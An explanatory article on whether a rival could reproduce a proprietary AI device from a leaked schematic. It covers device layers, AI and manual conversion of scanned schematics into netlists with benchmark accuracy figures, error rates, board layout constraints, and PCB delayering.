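# Reverse-engineering a proprietary AI device from a scanned schematic, and whether a rival could reproduce it

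## What an AI device is made of and what its schematic records

Reverse engineering means figuring out how an existing product works from the product itself or from incomplete documents about it. Companies use it to study competitors, keep old equipment running after its maker has dropped support, look for security flaws and sometimes make a copy. In electronics, the incomplete document is often a schematic. This is a drawing that shows a circuit's components and the electrical connections between them, but not their physical positions. Repair technicians and contract manufacturers work from schematics, and a printout or PDF can end up with a rival.

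An AI device is a product that runs a trained neural network or sends its user's requests to one elsewhere. Examples include a doorbell camera that recognises visitors and a speaker that answers questions. A scanned schematic describes one layer of such a device. Whether a rival with the schematic could reproduce the device depends on the other layers, who keeps the files that describe them, and what "reproduce" means.

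### The layers and the files that hold them

| Layer | What it consists of | Document or file that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Board circuit | The components and the connections between their pins | Schematic, plus the bill of materials (the list of exact parts, with values and manufacturers) |
| Board geometry | The position of each part and the path of each copper track | Board layout |
| Chips | Transistors, grouped into logic gates and memory elements | Design source code, gate-level netlist, chip layout |
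| Firmware | The software that starts and runs the hardware | Source code at the maker, a compiled program in the device |
| Model | An architecture (layer types, their sizes and their order) and weights (the numbers learned in training) | Weight file |
| Cloud service, if any | Software and often a larger model on the maker's servers | Server code and weight files that never enter the device |
| Manufacturing process | The steps, materials and machine settings that turn a layout into working chips | Process recipe at the chip factory |

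The board can be the simplest of these. CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi AI HAT+ 2 review* (2026) notes that the AI HAT+ 2, a $130 add-on that lets Raspberry Pi's small computers run a language model, has two main chips, 8 GB of memory and a neural accelerator, which is specialised in the arithmetic of neural networks. Raspberry Pi demonstrated the board translating French. That ability comes from a model file the owner installs afterwards, and at launch owners could choose from five language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights each. The file has to match the chip. When a customer asked whether software for the previous board would run on the new one, Naushir Patuck answered under Raspberry Pi's announcement that existing applications should work but would need model files compiled for the new accelerator.

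A weight file often contains the architecture too. One widely used format, GGUF, packs a whole model into a single file. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, puts a header first, then a list of labelled entries that name the architecture ("llama", for instance) and give its settings. The file then gives the name, dimensions, number format and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. Anyone who obtains such a file can load it with little further explanation, but the architecture entry is only a name, so the program that runs the model must contain the matching code. The maker of a proprietary device can use an undocumented format instead.

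A chip's design goes through several forms before manufacture. Engineers write a digital chip as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each clock tick. In logic synthesis, software translates this code into logic and maps it onto standard cells, a library of ready-made gates that the factory provides (*AutoEDA*, 2025). The result is the gate-level netlist, which lists the individual gates and memory elements and their connections. Physical design then turns the netlist into geometry. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps: dividing up the chip's area, laying out the power wiring, placing the cells, building the network that distributes the clock signal, and routing the remaining wires. The output is the chip layout, usually a GDS file. Physical design also needs a process design kit, the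 factory's own rules for one process node (a generation of chip manufacturing, such as 28 nm), so a finished layout is tied to that process.

Even a complete layout doesn't record how a chip is manufactured. *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*, a sales brochure from TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for paying clients, lists circuit extraction and process reverse engineering as separate services. Circuit extraction recovers transistors and wiring. Process reverse engineering reconstructs the order of the factory's steps, which are lithography (printing patterns with light), deposition (adding material) and etching (removing material). The brochure doesn't establish how well either service works, but the distinction is real, and knowing the order of the steps is not enough to carry them out.

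### What a small schematic contains

The beginner's tutorial from KiCad (2024), a free software suite for designing circuit boards, has the reader draw a circuit of three parts: a 3-volt coin cell, a 1,000-ohm resistor and a red light-emitting diode (LED). Each part gets a reference designator, a short label that is unique on the drawing. With the resistor on the positive side, the connections come to this:

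| Net | Pins it joins |
|---|---|
| VCC | Positive pin of the cell (BT1), first pin of the resistor (R1) |
| led | Second pin of the resistor (R1), positive pin of the LED (D1) |
| GND | Negative pin of the LED (D1), negative pin of the cell (BT1) |

A net is a set of component pins that are electrically joined. The three nets and the list of parts make up a netlist, the machine-readable form that design software needs. KiCad's *Generating Outputs* likewise defines a netlist as a list of symbols with their pins and a list of the connections between those pins. Mathematically, a netlist is a graph. *PCBnet* (2026), a dataset of more than 300 board schematics, writes each one as G = (V, E), where V is the set of component pins and E is the set of electrical connections. The graph has no coordinates, so many different boards can have the same netlist.

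Even this circuit's schematic leaves out a lot. The LED's value is "red", which describes thousands of products. In a real project, according to KiCad, the manufacturer's part number might be a better entry. The software compiles the bill of materials from such entries, so any vague entry stays vague in the list. The drawing alone also doesn't determine each part's footprint, the pattern of copper pads to which an assembler solders it. The designer picks that separately, and many components have several possible footprints. The designer then lays out the board by placing the footprints and drawing copper tracks between them, taking into account the tracks' resistance and interference between neighbouring tracks.

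To calculate how much current flows, a reader needs the LED's voltage drop, which the schematic doesn't give but the LED's datasheet, the manufacturer's description of the part, does. A typical red LED drops about 2 volts, which leaves 1 volt across the resistor, so the current is about 1 milliamp. KiCad can check a schematic for unconnected pins and similar mistakes, but its tutorial warns that passing the check doesn't guarantee that the design works.

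### Chips as labelled rectangles

A datasheet supplies most of what a schematic leaves out about resistors and LEDs, but for a chip the schematic can leave out nearly the whole design. Another example from KiCad, a filter circuit with eight components, includes an amplifier chip. Its entry in the netlist consists of the designator U1, the part name AD8051 and some references, including one to a separate file that a simulator needs to imitate the chip. The netlist does not describe the amplifier's internal circuitry.

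Google's *Coral Accelerator Module datasheet* (2020) describes a neural accelerator that measures 15 by 10 millimetres and performs up to 4 trillion operations per second. On a board schematic it is one rectangle with 120 numbered pins. Of these, 87 go to ground, 13 supply power and 5 are reserved. The other 15 carry signals for data, clock, reset, temperature warnings and power control. A reader can tell from the pins that the part connects to its host over one of two standard interfaces, PCIe or USB, but not how the multiplications inside are organised or which model the device runs.

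Connecting all 120 pins correctly would still not be enough to get the module working. Google requires certain pairs of signal tracks to have equal total length, and because the wires inside the module differ slightly (149.6 against 158.5 thousandths of an inch for the PCIe clock pair), the board designer has to make up the difference on the board. The module draws less than half an amp on average but can jump to about 3 amps while a model runs. The size of the jumps varies with the model, so the power supply has to suit software that isn't shown on the schematic. The module also needs Google's driver and runtime, the programs through which a host computer operates it. All of this is in a public datasheet because Google wanted customers to build the module into their products, whereas a company that makes a chip only for itself has no reason to publish one.

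Engineers also use the word "schematic" for drawings of a chip's interior, and people who hear that a device's schematic has leaked may picture one of those. A transistor-level schematic shows single transistors and the wires between them. Designers of analog circuits, such as the amplifier above, use these. A gate-level schematic shows logic gates and memory elements, each of which stands for several transistors. Board schematics use many more kinds of symbol. *OmniSch* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,480 categories of symbol in its own set of board schematics, against 12 in AMSNet, a set of analog and mixed-signal circuits. Boards combine thousands of kinds of finished product, while a chip repeats a few kinds of element an enormous number of times.

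A chip's gate-level description can be enormous. Li and colleagues tested their layout software on a 16-bit multiplier with 342 cells, a small processor core with 15,012, and the large version of NVDLA, an openly published neural accelerator, with 1,478,865. A board schematic would show that accelerator, too, as one rectangle. Nobody reads a gate-level description of this size as a drawing, and in practice it exists only as a netlist file. Modern digital chips contain from hundreds of thousands to billions of transistors, according to *SoK*, a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering by Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026). A rival without the chip maker's files has to recover the gate-level netlist from the silicon by photographing it layer by layer.

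### Exact clone and functional equivalent

A rival trying to reproduce a device can aim for an exact clone, which has the same circuit, chips and software as the original, or a functional equivalent, which is a different design that does the same job about as well.

To make an exact clone, a rival needs the contents of every layer, including details that no user would notice, and can check the clone by comparing it with the original part by part and byte by byte. This takes little understanding of the design. The rival can copy a firmware file without reading it, and can solder on a chip without knowing how it works, provided that someone will supply the chip. A functional equivalent requires none of the original's files but more understanding. The rival has to know what the device does, how well, how fast and on how much power, and needs engineers who can design something that matches. The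 rival can check the result by measuring it against the original, but people may disagree about whether it works "about as well".

Chip design offers a small demonstration of the second route. In *NL2GDS*, Eland, Thiyagalingam and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn plain-language descriptions of circuits into RTL code, which open-source tools then turned into a finished layout. On two standard sets of benchmark circuits, the resulting designs used up to 36% less area and up to 70% less power than the baseline designs. The experiment shows that a layout can start from only a description of what the circuit should do, but the benchmark circuits are tiny compared with an AI accelerator, so it isn't evidence that a rival could replace one this way.

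A schematic gives a rival one of the several layers needed to clone a device. It also helps a rival who wants only an equivalent, because the choice of parts limits what the device can do and so hints at the layers the schematic omits. Raspberry Pi's *AI HAT+* documentation states that the 8 GB of memory on the newer board allows language models of up to about 6 billion parameters (roughly, weights). A rival who sees an 8 GB memory chip beside an accelerator, and no network connection, can infer a similar limit on the hidden model's size.

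The choice between the two aims can also differ from layer to layer. The same documentation calls the company's discontinued AI Kit "functionally equivalent" to one variant of the AI HAT+. Both use the same accelerator chip, so the equivalence is between the boards around it. Similarly, a rival might clone a circuit board, buy the original chips and load its own model.

### One device in three versions

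An imaginary device might have 300 components and 1,000 pin-to-pin connections, where a net that joins five pins counts as four connections because that is the fewest links that can join them. Its schematic would be large but plausible, since the 1,854 board schematics that Lu and colleagues gathered from open-source hardware projects have 59 component symbols on average and up to about 440.

Version A uses standard chips, which any manufacturer can order, and sends each request over the internet to a model on the maker's servers. The device stores no weights, so the model can be far larger than one that would fit inside it. According to Raspberry Pi, the big cloud language models have 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters, while those that run on its own board have 1 to 7 billion.

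Version B also uses standard chips but stores its model in the device. The model has 1 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, which makes 4 billion bits, or 0.5 GB. Google's Gemma 3 1B is a real model of this size. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) gives 2 GB for its weights at their original 16 bits each and 0.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing weights at lower precision tends to make a model worse, so Google trained this one for about 5,000 more steps to limit the loss in quality. A running model also needs memory beyond the 0.5 GB of weights to keep track of the conversation. A model of this size is small by 2026 standards. Google estimates 2.9 GB at 4 bits for Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of its newer family, or 1.1 GB in a version for mobile devices.

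Version C holds the same model as version B but runs it on a custom AI chip that the maker designed for its own products and does not sell. The schematics of B and C could be almost identical. The accelerator's rectangle in version B is labeled with the part number of a chip that is on sale and has a datasheet, while in version C it is labeled with the maker's internal code and the names of the pins.

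## From a scanned drawing to a netlist

Design software can't build a board from a picture, so a rival with a scanned schematic first has to turn it into a netlist. For the imaginary device, the netlist should contain 300 components and 1,000 connections, all taken from the symbols, lines and text in the image. The job is much the same for all three versions of the device.

A leaked schematic may be a scan or a file exported from a design program. *PCB-QA* (2026) notes that engineers often exchange schematics as PDFs because a PDF isn't tied to one design program. An exported PDF usually stores its text as text and its lines as coordinates, so software can read both directly. A scan or photograph contains only pixels, so software has to infer the text and lines from the image.

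### Finding the symbols and reading the text

Conversion software usually works in steps: it finds the symbols, reads the text, traces the wires, matches the labels to the parts and writes the netlist. *SINA* (Aldowaish, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that works this way. The program starts with an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each thing it recognises in an image and names its type. The group trained the detector on more than 700 schematics, including scanned textbook pages and hand-drawn sketches. On 75 test drawings, it found 99% of the components, and 93% of its detections were correct. The general-purpose model GPT-4o then makes its own list of the components, and the program flags any disagreement for the user.

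Optical character recognition (OCR) can read the text in a schematic, and it works much better if the software first finds where the text is. *PCBnet* reports that one OCR program read 78.65% of characters correctly when it processed whole board schematics and 93.67% when it received only the patches that contained text. In many of the remaining errors, the program confused 1, l and I, confused 0 and O, or missed underscores. To fix these, the *PCBnet* software sends doubtful readings to a language model with a list of common naming conventions, then shows a close-up of the text to a model that can process images. It also uses the type of the neighbouring component, since a resistor's label should start with R. These corrections raised accuracy to 98.57%.

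That figure is for characters, but 3.59% of words were still wrong. If each of the device's 300 components has a one-word designator and a one-word value, about 22 of those 600 labels would contain a mistake.

Schematics often join distant pins by name instead of drawing a line between them. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SchGen* that two labels with the same name count as electrically connected. So while a wrong digit in a resistor's value changes how the circuit behaves but leaves the wiring intact, a wrong character in a net's name can break the wiring. If the software reads one "RESET_1" label correctly and the other as "RESET_l", the netlist will have two nets where the circuit has one.

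### Tracing the wires

SINA traces wires using connected-component labelling, where "component" means a patch of touching pixels, not an electronic part. It first covers up all the symbols so that only the wires remain. It then gives touching wire pixels the same number, so each unbroken piece of wire gets its own number.

In the circuit with a coin cell, a resistor and an LED, covering the three parts leaves three pieces of wire, each of which is a net. VCC connects the cell's positive pin to the resistor, led connects the resistor to the LED, and GND connects the LED to the cell's negative pin. SINA discards pieces that touch fewer than two components, which are mostly stubs and stray marks. It also merges pieces that belong together without touching, such as wires that end in separate ground symbols. It then works out which pins are on each net from where the pieces meet the edges of the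 components' boxes. SINA can follow curved or crooked wires, unlike older programs that searched for straight lines.

Labelling fails where two unconnected wires cross. By convention, crossing wires connect only if a dot marks the junction, but their pixels touch either way, so labelling would merge the two separate nets. If one is power and the other ground, the netlist now contains a short circuit.

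SINA handles crossings separately. It erases the symbols and the junction dots (presumably so that real junctions aren't mistaken for crossings), finds the individual line segments, and checks whether any two perpendicular segments intersect. For each crossing, it makes two copies of the drawing, one with the vertical wire cut and one with the horizontal wire cut. It puts an imaginary "bridge" part at the ends of the cut wire, traces each copy as usual, and then merges the two netlists, using the bridges to work out what the cut wire should connect.

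In the group's test, SINA found 87% of the crossings and reported none that didn't exist. The wires at a missed crossing stay joined in the image, so a drawing with 100 crossings could end up with about 13 false connections.

General-purpose AI models also have trouble telling whether two wires are joined or only crossed. Luo and colleagues used models such as GPT-5 to redraw schematics from images by writing code that places symbols and wires in KiCad. Using the code's error messages to revise its work, the model reproduced the symbols accurately within five rounds, but it still had trouble with the wire crossings, so human engineers corrected the drafts.

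*Circuit-MLLM* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Many methods for reasoning about images examine rectangular regions one by one, which splits a long, thin wire into fragments. Others process the image from top left to bottom right, an order unrelated to the circuit. The group trained a model to start at one component and follow the wire to the components at the other end. Its average score on the group's own set of circuit questions was 25% higher than GPT-5.1's.

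### Writing the netlist and checking the wiring

In SINA's last step, GPT-4o receives the text, the list of connections and the original image. It assigns the labels to the parts and writes a netlist in the format of SPICE, a widely used circuit simulator. *Circuit-Think* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example netlist with two transistors. One line is "M1 node4 node3 node5 NMOS", which means M1 is an NMOS transistor whose three terminals connect to nodes 4, 3 and 5 (a node is the same as a net). The line for the other transistor, M2, also contains node3, so the two transistors are connected there.

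The node numbers are arbitrary, so swapping the names node3 and node5 throughout the file wouldn't change the circuit, and comparing two netlists as text is no use. Aldowaish and colleagues instead turn each netlist into a graph, with a point for each component and each net, and a line wherever a component touches a net. They then test whether the wiring is the same by checking for graph isomorphism, which means that the points of one graph can be matched one to one with the points of the other so that all the lines agree.

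The isomorphism test ignores which label is on which part. In one circuit, SINA swapped the resistors R1 and R2, and the result passed the test but behaved differently in simulation.

SINA's headline netlist accuracy of 96.67% is the product of three scores: 97.55% for reading text, 99.7% for detecting components and 99.4% for circuit structure. It isn't the share of netlists that were correct. Of the 40 test circuits, 37 had the right wiring and 36 also gave the right output in simulation, to within 5%.

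The test was also fairly easy. All 40 drawings showed circuits inside chips, and the group left out any with crossing wires because Masala-CHAI, the program they were comparing SINA with, can't handle them. The imaginary device has 300 components, and the test circuits were probably much smaller. About 90% of the schematics in SINA's database have 20 components or fewer, and the 75 drawings in the component-detection test had about 13 each.

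### Results on board schematics

On a board schematic, most chips are plain rectangles with pins in different places, so the software can't infer the pin positions from the symbol's shape. SINA uses a separate procedure for boards. It erases the text, thins every wire to one pixel wide and looks for places where a line ends at a rectangle. On more than 50 board schematics with about 3,300 pins, it found 97.1% of the pins, and 93.6% of the pins it reported were real. Scanning the edges of the rectangles instead found only 30.7% of the pins. Aldowaish and colleagues don't report accuracy for complete board netlists.

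The software in *PCBnet* scored 94.54% on component detection and recovered 84.47% of pin-to-pin connections. Connections are harder than parts or text because the software has to get several things right for each one, including both pins and the whole wire between them. General-purpose models did far worse, with Gemini 3 Pro recovering 9.26% of the connections, GPT-5.4 8.74% and Claude Opus 4.6 7.91%. The researchers kept a tenth of their 300 or so real designs for testing, so the 84.47% was measured on about 30 designs from the same sources as the training data. The software could be less accurate on drawings in a company's in-house style.

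Lu and colleagues ran a larger test, OmniSch, on about 185 real board schematics. These were a tenth of their 1,854 schematics, held back for testing. They scored nets by F1, which combines the share of true nets that a system finds with the share of its reported nets that are correct. Human engineers scored 98.67%. A pipeline of conventional image-processing steps, similar in outline to the *PCBnet* software, scored 58.71%.

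The paper gives two different best scores for general-purpose models. The text reports 27.44%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the results table lists 42.37% for Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen3.5-122B isn't in the paper's list of tested models, so its row may be a later addition. Even the higher score is less than half the engineers' score.

These scores come from a single attempt with no examples, and the models can do better with help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored under 20% on nets without examples and 55.75% with a few. Lu and colleagues also let models crop and enlarge parts of a drawing. GPT-5.2 then got 69.48% of symbol names right when it had to find the symbol itself and 85.65% when given the location, so part of the difficulty is finding the symbol.

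### Newer and specialised models

*SGAnalog* (Li and Ding, 2026) tested more recent models on 66 transistor-level schematics from open-source chip projects. A netlist counted as correct only if all its wiring was right. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 56.1% of the drawings, Claude Opus 5 on 51.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol on 42.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 39.4%. The older GPT-5 scored 13.6%, so scores have risen quickly, and later models will probably do better.

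The circuits were small, however, with no more than 49 transistors, and most of the models did much worse on circuits with 15 or more than on those with 5 to 14. Their mistakes were in the wiring, and when a model got that right, it also read nearly all the printed transistor sizes correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that boards are much harder. It scored only 27.06% on nets in Lu and colleagues' test, though that score isn't directly comparable with Li and Ding's, because it gives partial credit for individual nets and theirs doesn't.

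All 66 circuits are public, so some may also have been in the models' training data. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 62.3% of the circuits that were older than its training cutoff but only 30.8% of the 13 newer ones. The newer circuits may be harder, and two models with earlier cutoffs showed no consistent gap between older and newer circuits. But a proprietary schematic would normally be new to the model, so the lower figure may be the better estimate of its success rate on such schematics.

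How a model fails also matters to a rival who plans to correct the output by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer netlists completely right than Claude Opus 5, but its wrong netlists tended to be nearly right, while Opus 5's were often badly wrong.

Specialised training can make up for a model's small size. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to identify a circuit's external connections first, then its devices, then the connections between them, and rewarded it for getting each step right. It reached 73.27% netlist accuracy on their test set, against 39.08% for GPT-4o. Without the step-by-step procedure, it scored 35.38%. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit, so these scores aren't comparable with Li and Ding's. A rival with a single drawing has little reason to train a model, but could use one that someone else has published.

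### The effect of scan quality

Most of these tests used clean images exported from design software. A leaked drawing may be a photocopy or a phone picture of a screen. Lu and colleagues repeated their test with low-resolution versions of the same schematics, with these F1 scores for nets:

| System | Normal resolution | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 42.37% | 18.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.06% | 11.01% |
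| GPT-5.2 | 19.87% | 6.12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.48% | 11.58% |
| Conventional image-processing pipeline | 58.71% | 61.56% |

Three of the four general-purpose models lost more than half their score when the images were shrunk. The conventional pipeline's score for nets did not fall, but its score for net names fell from 66.13% to 49.51%, perhaps because shrinking an image blurs letters but leaves lines traceable. With a poor scan, a rival might therefore use conventional software to trace the wires and have a person read the labels.

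A scan can be crooked, creased or speckled as well as low in resolution. A speck on a crossing looks like a junction dot, and a junction looks like a crossing if its dot has faded. A gap in a faint line splits one net into two. The resolution test doesn't measure the effect of these defects, so its results are probably optimistic for an old photocopy.

### How many errors would remain

If software gets each connection right with probability p, it will make n × (1 − p) errors on average in a netlist of n connections. If the errors are also independent of each other, the chance that the whole netlist is right is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For the device's 1,000 connections:

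| Accuracy per connection | Average number wrong | Chance that all 1,000 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 84.47% (*PCBnet*) | 155 | practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

For a schematic with about 1,000 connections, even software that was 99.9% accurate per connection would usually produce a netlist with at least one mistake. It would need to be about 99.995% accurate per connection to have a 95% chance of producing a perfect netlist.

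Real errors are not independent, because one misread label or overlooked crossing can spoil several connections at once. This makes a perfect result more likely at the same average accuracy. If errors always came in groups of five, an accuracy of 99.9% would mean an average of 0.2 groups per netlist, and the chance of no errors would be about 82%. Grouping doesn't reduce the average of 155 wrong connections at *PCBnet*'s accuracy. That number may be too low, since *PCBnet* measures the share of real connections that its software recovers, which doesn't seem to count false connections that the software adds.

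How much an error matters depends on where it is. A chip with a missing power connection may not start, while a missing connection to a test point, a pad used only for measurements, would probably go unnoticed. A rival can't tell in advance which kind the remaining errors are, so someone has to look for them.

### Catching the errors

The easiest method is an electrical rule check like KiCad's, which can find unconnected pins and outputs that drive the same net. This catches many missing wires and some false junctions. It won't detect that the software has swapped two data lines, because the swapped circuit breaks no general rule.

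Checking the netlist against datasheets catches more errors, because datasheets list what each pin of a chip is for. If the netlist connects a supply pin to a data signal, either the pin or the signal is wrong. Zou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PCBSchemaGen Benchmarks*, describe a program that automates this kind of check by comparing a schematic's pin assignments and wiring with constraints taken from real chips' datasheets. They built it to judge schematics designed by AI, but it could also check a transcribed one. The main paper, *PCBSchemaGen* (2026), reports applying the program without changes to 165 tasks involving 439 commercial chips that weren't in the set used to develop it. The check needs a datasheet, so it would help little with the custom accelerator in version C.

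A simulator can calculate the circuit's voltages and currents, and implausible values can expose mistakes that a visual comparison misses. Simulation requires a description of how each part behaves, which a netlist alone doesn't contain. These descriptions are easy to find for resistors and amplifiers but often not for complex digital chips, so in practice a rival would simulate only parts of the board, such as the power supply. *EDA Bench*, a set of 35 tasks in which AI agents reconstruct open-hardware boards in KiCad, tests whether the resulting circuits work electrically, because an agent can produce a project that looks plausible but fails.

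The last check is a review by an experienced engineer, who knows what the circuit around a voltage regulator normally looks like and will notice if a capacitor is missing. This requires understanding the circuit as well as reading the drawing, and AI models have been weaker at understanding. *CircuitSense* (Akbari, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models scored above 85% on recognising components and the layout of connections, but below 19% on deriving a circuit's equations and analysing it. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

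### Doing the job by hand

A skilled person can do the conversion without any of this software. The engineer opens the scan next to a program such as KiCad, places each symbol, draws each wire and ticks it off on the scan. The program then exports the netlist. Aldowaish and colleagues call manual transcription slow and error-prone, which is a serious problem for researchers who want thousands of netlists to train AI models, but a rival needs only one. At a minute per connection, 1,000 connections would take about 17 hours, or roughly two working days.

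Engineers make mistakes too. If the 98.67% accuracy from Lu and colleagues' test applied to single connections, a netlist of 1,000 connections would contain about 13 errors. A second engineer could transcribe the drawing separately, and a program could list every difference between the two versions. If their errors were independent and occurred at that rate, both engineers would be wrong about the same connection about 0.2 times in 1,000. They are more likely to make the same mistake where the scan is illegible. A rival who owns one of the devices can check those connections with a multimeter.

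The quickest approach is probably to have software make a draft and an engineer correct it. Luo and colleagues built a collection of 2,105 editable schematics this way, many from published images. How much time this saves depends on how accurate the draft is. To find 155 wrong connections among 1,000, the engineer would have to check all 1,000, and might prefer to start from scratch.

A maker can't do much to prevent any of this once the drawing is out. It could give repairers a version without net names, but that might not stop even the software. When Li and Ding removed the designers' labels, the share of netlists that Claude Opus 5 got completely right fell from 51.5% to 36.4%. In Lu and colleagues' test, removing all text raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on nets from 19.39% to 55.32%, though those two numbers may not be comparable because the scoring matches pins partly by their text.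 An engineer can trace an unlabelled wire anyway. Leaving out the part numbers would hurt a rival more, because a netlist with perfect wiring doesn't help much if nobody knows which chips to buy, but it would also make the drawing less useful to repairers.

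## From a netlist to a working circuit board

A rival who loads the corrected netlist into a board-design program will see 300 parts joined by straight lines, one for each connection. To turn that into a board, the rival has to choose exact parts, place them, route the copper tracks, decide on the layers, and plan how to deliver power and remove heat. Electronics companies do this routinely, and makers of standard chips publish layout guidelines. But the netlist doesn't include the original maker's choices, and on a high-speed board a bad choice can stop the device from working.

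### Parts, power and heat

A value such as "10 µF" describes many capacitors, which differ in size, voltage limit and material. Some ceramic capacitors lose more than half their capacitance near their rated voltage, so a cheap substitute can match the schematic and still leave a chip short of power.

Software can also depend on a part's exact value. Raspberry Pi sells its Compute Module 5, a small computer on a plug-in board, with different amounts of memory, and resistors on the board identify the version. Each forms a voltage divider with a 10,000-ohm resistor, and a chip measures the resulting voltage. A second 10,000-ohm resistor would halve the voltage, and other values would produce other fractions. With the wrong resistor, the software could misidentify the memory.

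Placement involves constraints that a netlist doesn't record. In an interview on Raspberry Pi's website, the CM5's designer, Dominic Plunkett, said he kept the processor where it was on the previous model so that customers' heatsinks would still fit. That left so little room that another chip, the RP1, hung off the edge of the board for weeks. Heat matters because a chip's temperature rises above that of the surrounding air by its power multiplied by its thermal resistance. At 5 watts and 15°C per watt, the chip would run 75°C hotter than the air. The thermal resistance depends on the heatsink, the airflow and the copper under the chip.

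Power delivery requires a similar calculation. Suppose an accelerator runs at 0.8 volts, tolerates a 5% dip and can suddenly draw 3 amps more. The voltage can fall by at most 0.04 volts, so the path that supplies the extra current can have a resistance of only 0.04 / 3, or about 0.013 ohms. To achieve this, designers devote whole copper layers to power and ground. Of the CM5's ten copper layers, four serve mainly as ground and two mainly as power. Designers also put capacitors right beside the chip to supply the first rush of current. A capacitor at the far end of the board would have the same entry in the netlist but be much less effective.

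### Two boards with the same netlist

Two boards with identical netlists can behave differently, for example in the link between the processor and its memory. If each data track carries 4 billion bits per second, each bit lasts 250 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Signals travel about 15 centimetres per nanosecond on a typical board, so each extra millimetre of track adds about 7 picoseconds of delay.

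A timing signal on a separate track sets when the receiving chip reads each bit, ideally in the middle, 125 picoseconds after the bit starts. If a data track on the copied board is 15 millimetres longer than the timing track, its bits arrive 100 picoseconds late. The chip then reads each bit only 25 picoseconds after it starts, when the voltage may still be changing. Many memory controllers measure such delays at start-up and correct for some of them, so a small mismatch may do no harm.

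Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in a signal as it travels along a track. It depends on the track's width, the insulating material and the distance to the nearest ground layer. By a common approximation, a track 0.15 mm wide has an impedance of about 50 ohms if it runs 0.1 mm above a ground layer, and about 75 ohms at 0.2 mm. Where the impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, a fraction (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁) of the voltage reflects. A change from 50 to 75 ohms therefore reflects 25/125, or 20%, of the voltage, and the reflection can distort later bits. So a rival who copies every track exactly can still get an unreliable link if the factory uses thicker insulation.

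Noise reduces the remaining margin. Fast signals disturb neighbouring tracks, and many outputs switching at once make the supply voltage dip. A board with little margin may pass a short test, then crash when it gets hot or when running the model draws more power.

These are familiar problems. A rival can ask the factory for 50-ohm tracks, and the factory will adjust their width to suit its own materials. The rival would probably need a few prototypes and good measuring equipment, but not the original maker's layout.

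### What owning the device adds

If the device is on sale, the rival can see how the maker solved these problems. The chips have printed part numbers, and an engineer can remove the small parts and measure their values. A machine with moving probes can automatically test the connections between all the exposed pads, but it produces only a netlist, not the shape of the copper.

An engineer can see the copper inside a board by removing its layers one at a time, which is called delayering. Joe Grand's *Introduction to Delayering and Reversing PCBs* demonstrates this on a four-layer board. Grand photographs each layer, lines up the photos in an image editor, makes them partly transparent and colours in one connection at a time, drawing the schematic as he goes. He calls the process manual, time-consuming and often difficult.

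With money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, he also compared ways of reaching or seeing the inner layers:

| Method | Board | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand sanding | Four layers | Second layer exposed in about 20 minutes, with some wear at the edges |
| Computer-controlled milling | A 23 by 15 mm area of the ten-layer iPhone 4 board | Layers 2 to 5 exposed in about two hours, with some tracks apparently missing |
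| Precision surface grinding | Six layers | All four inner layers clearly visible |
| Ordinary X-ray | Four layers | All layers superimposed, so it was hard to tell which track was on which |
| Computed tomography (CT), which combines X-rays from many angles | Part of a four-layer board | Each layer visible after 36 minutes of scanning and 3 of processing |

Grand already had the layouts for the board in the CT test, and the scan matched them. CT also leaves the board intact, though a rival who can buy a second device has little reason to preserve the first. Scanning more of the board at once captures less detail, so a whole board takes several scans. Scanning and processing a six-layer board of about 13 by 20 centimetres can take more than 18 hours, whereas a skilled operator can mill and photograph one in under two hours.

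Eric Schlaepfer's reconstruction of the CM5 shows how far one engineer can get with a modern board. He removed and measured the parts, sanded through all ten layers, and scanned each layer at 9,600 dots per inch (less than 0.003 mm per pixel). He then traced the images in KiCad. Schlaepfer announced the work on 24 August 2025, according to *Reverse Engineering ALL the Raspberry Pis* (Geerling, 2025), but he doesn't say how many hours it took.

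The published schematic and layout are useful for study and repair, but Schlaepfer warns that they aren't meant for manufacture. Critical signal properties are wrong, some footprints don't match exactly, and he didn't reconstruct the bill of materials. He also listed 33 chip pins that he couldn't identify because the board leaves them unconnected. His layer thicknesses are approximate because he measured them with digital calipers. The insulation under the top layer measured 0.045 mm, and such calipers typically read in steps of 0.01 mm, so the error could be a fifth of the thickness, which is enough to change the impedance noticeably.

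Better measurements could fix that, but not the shortage of chips. Halfacree points out in *Eric Schlaepfer Tears a Raspberry Pi Compute Module 5 Down* that Raspberry Pi and Broadcom don't normally supply the module's processor or its RP1 chip except on finished boards. A copyist could take the chips from those boards, but each copy would use up one original. Geerling mentions that Jonathan Clark moved the chips from another Raspberry Pi computer, the Zero 2 W, to a board of a different shape.

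### The Pravetz computers

A copy can reach mass production when the chips are available. Sgurev (2020), in *Contributions of the Department of Engineering Sciences*, reports that the engineer Ivan Marangozov and a small team at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences quickly developed a personal computer called the IMKO-2 in 1980. The education ministry ordered 200 for schools, and a factory later mass-produced it as the Pravetz-82.

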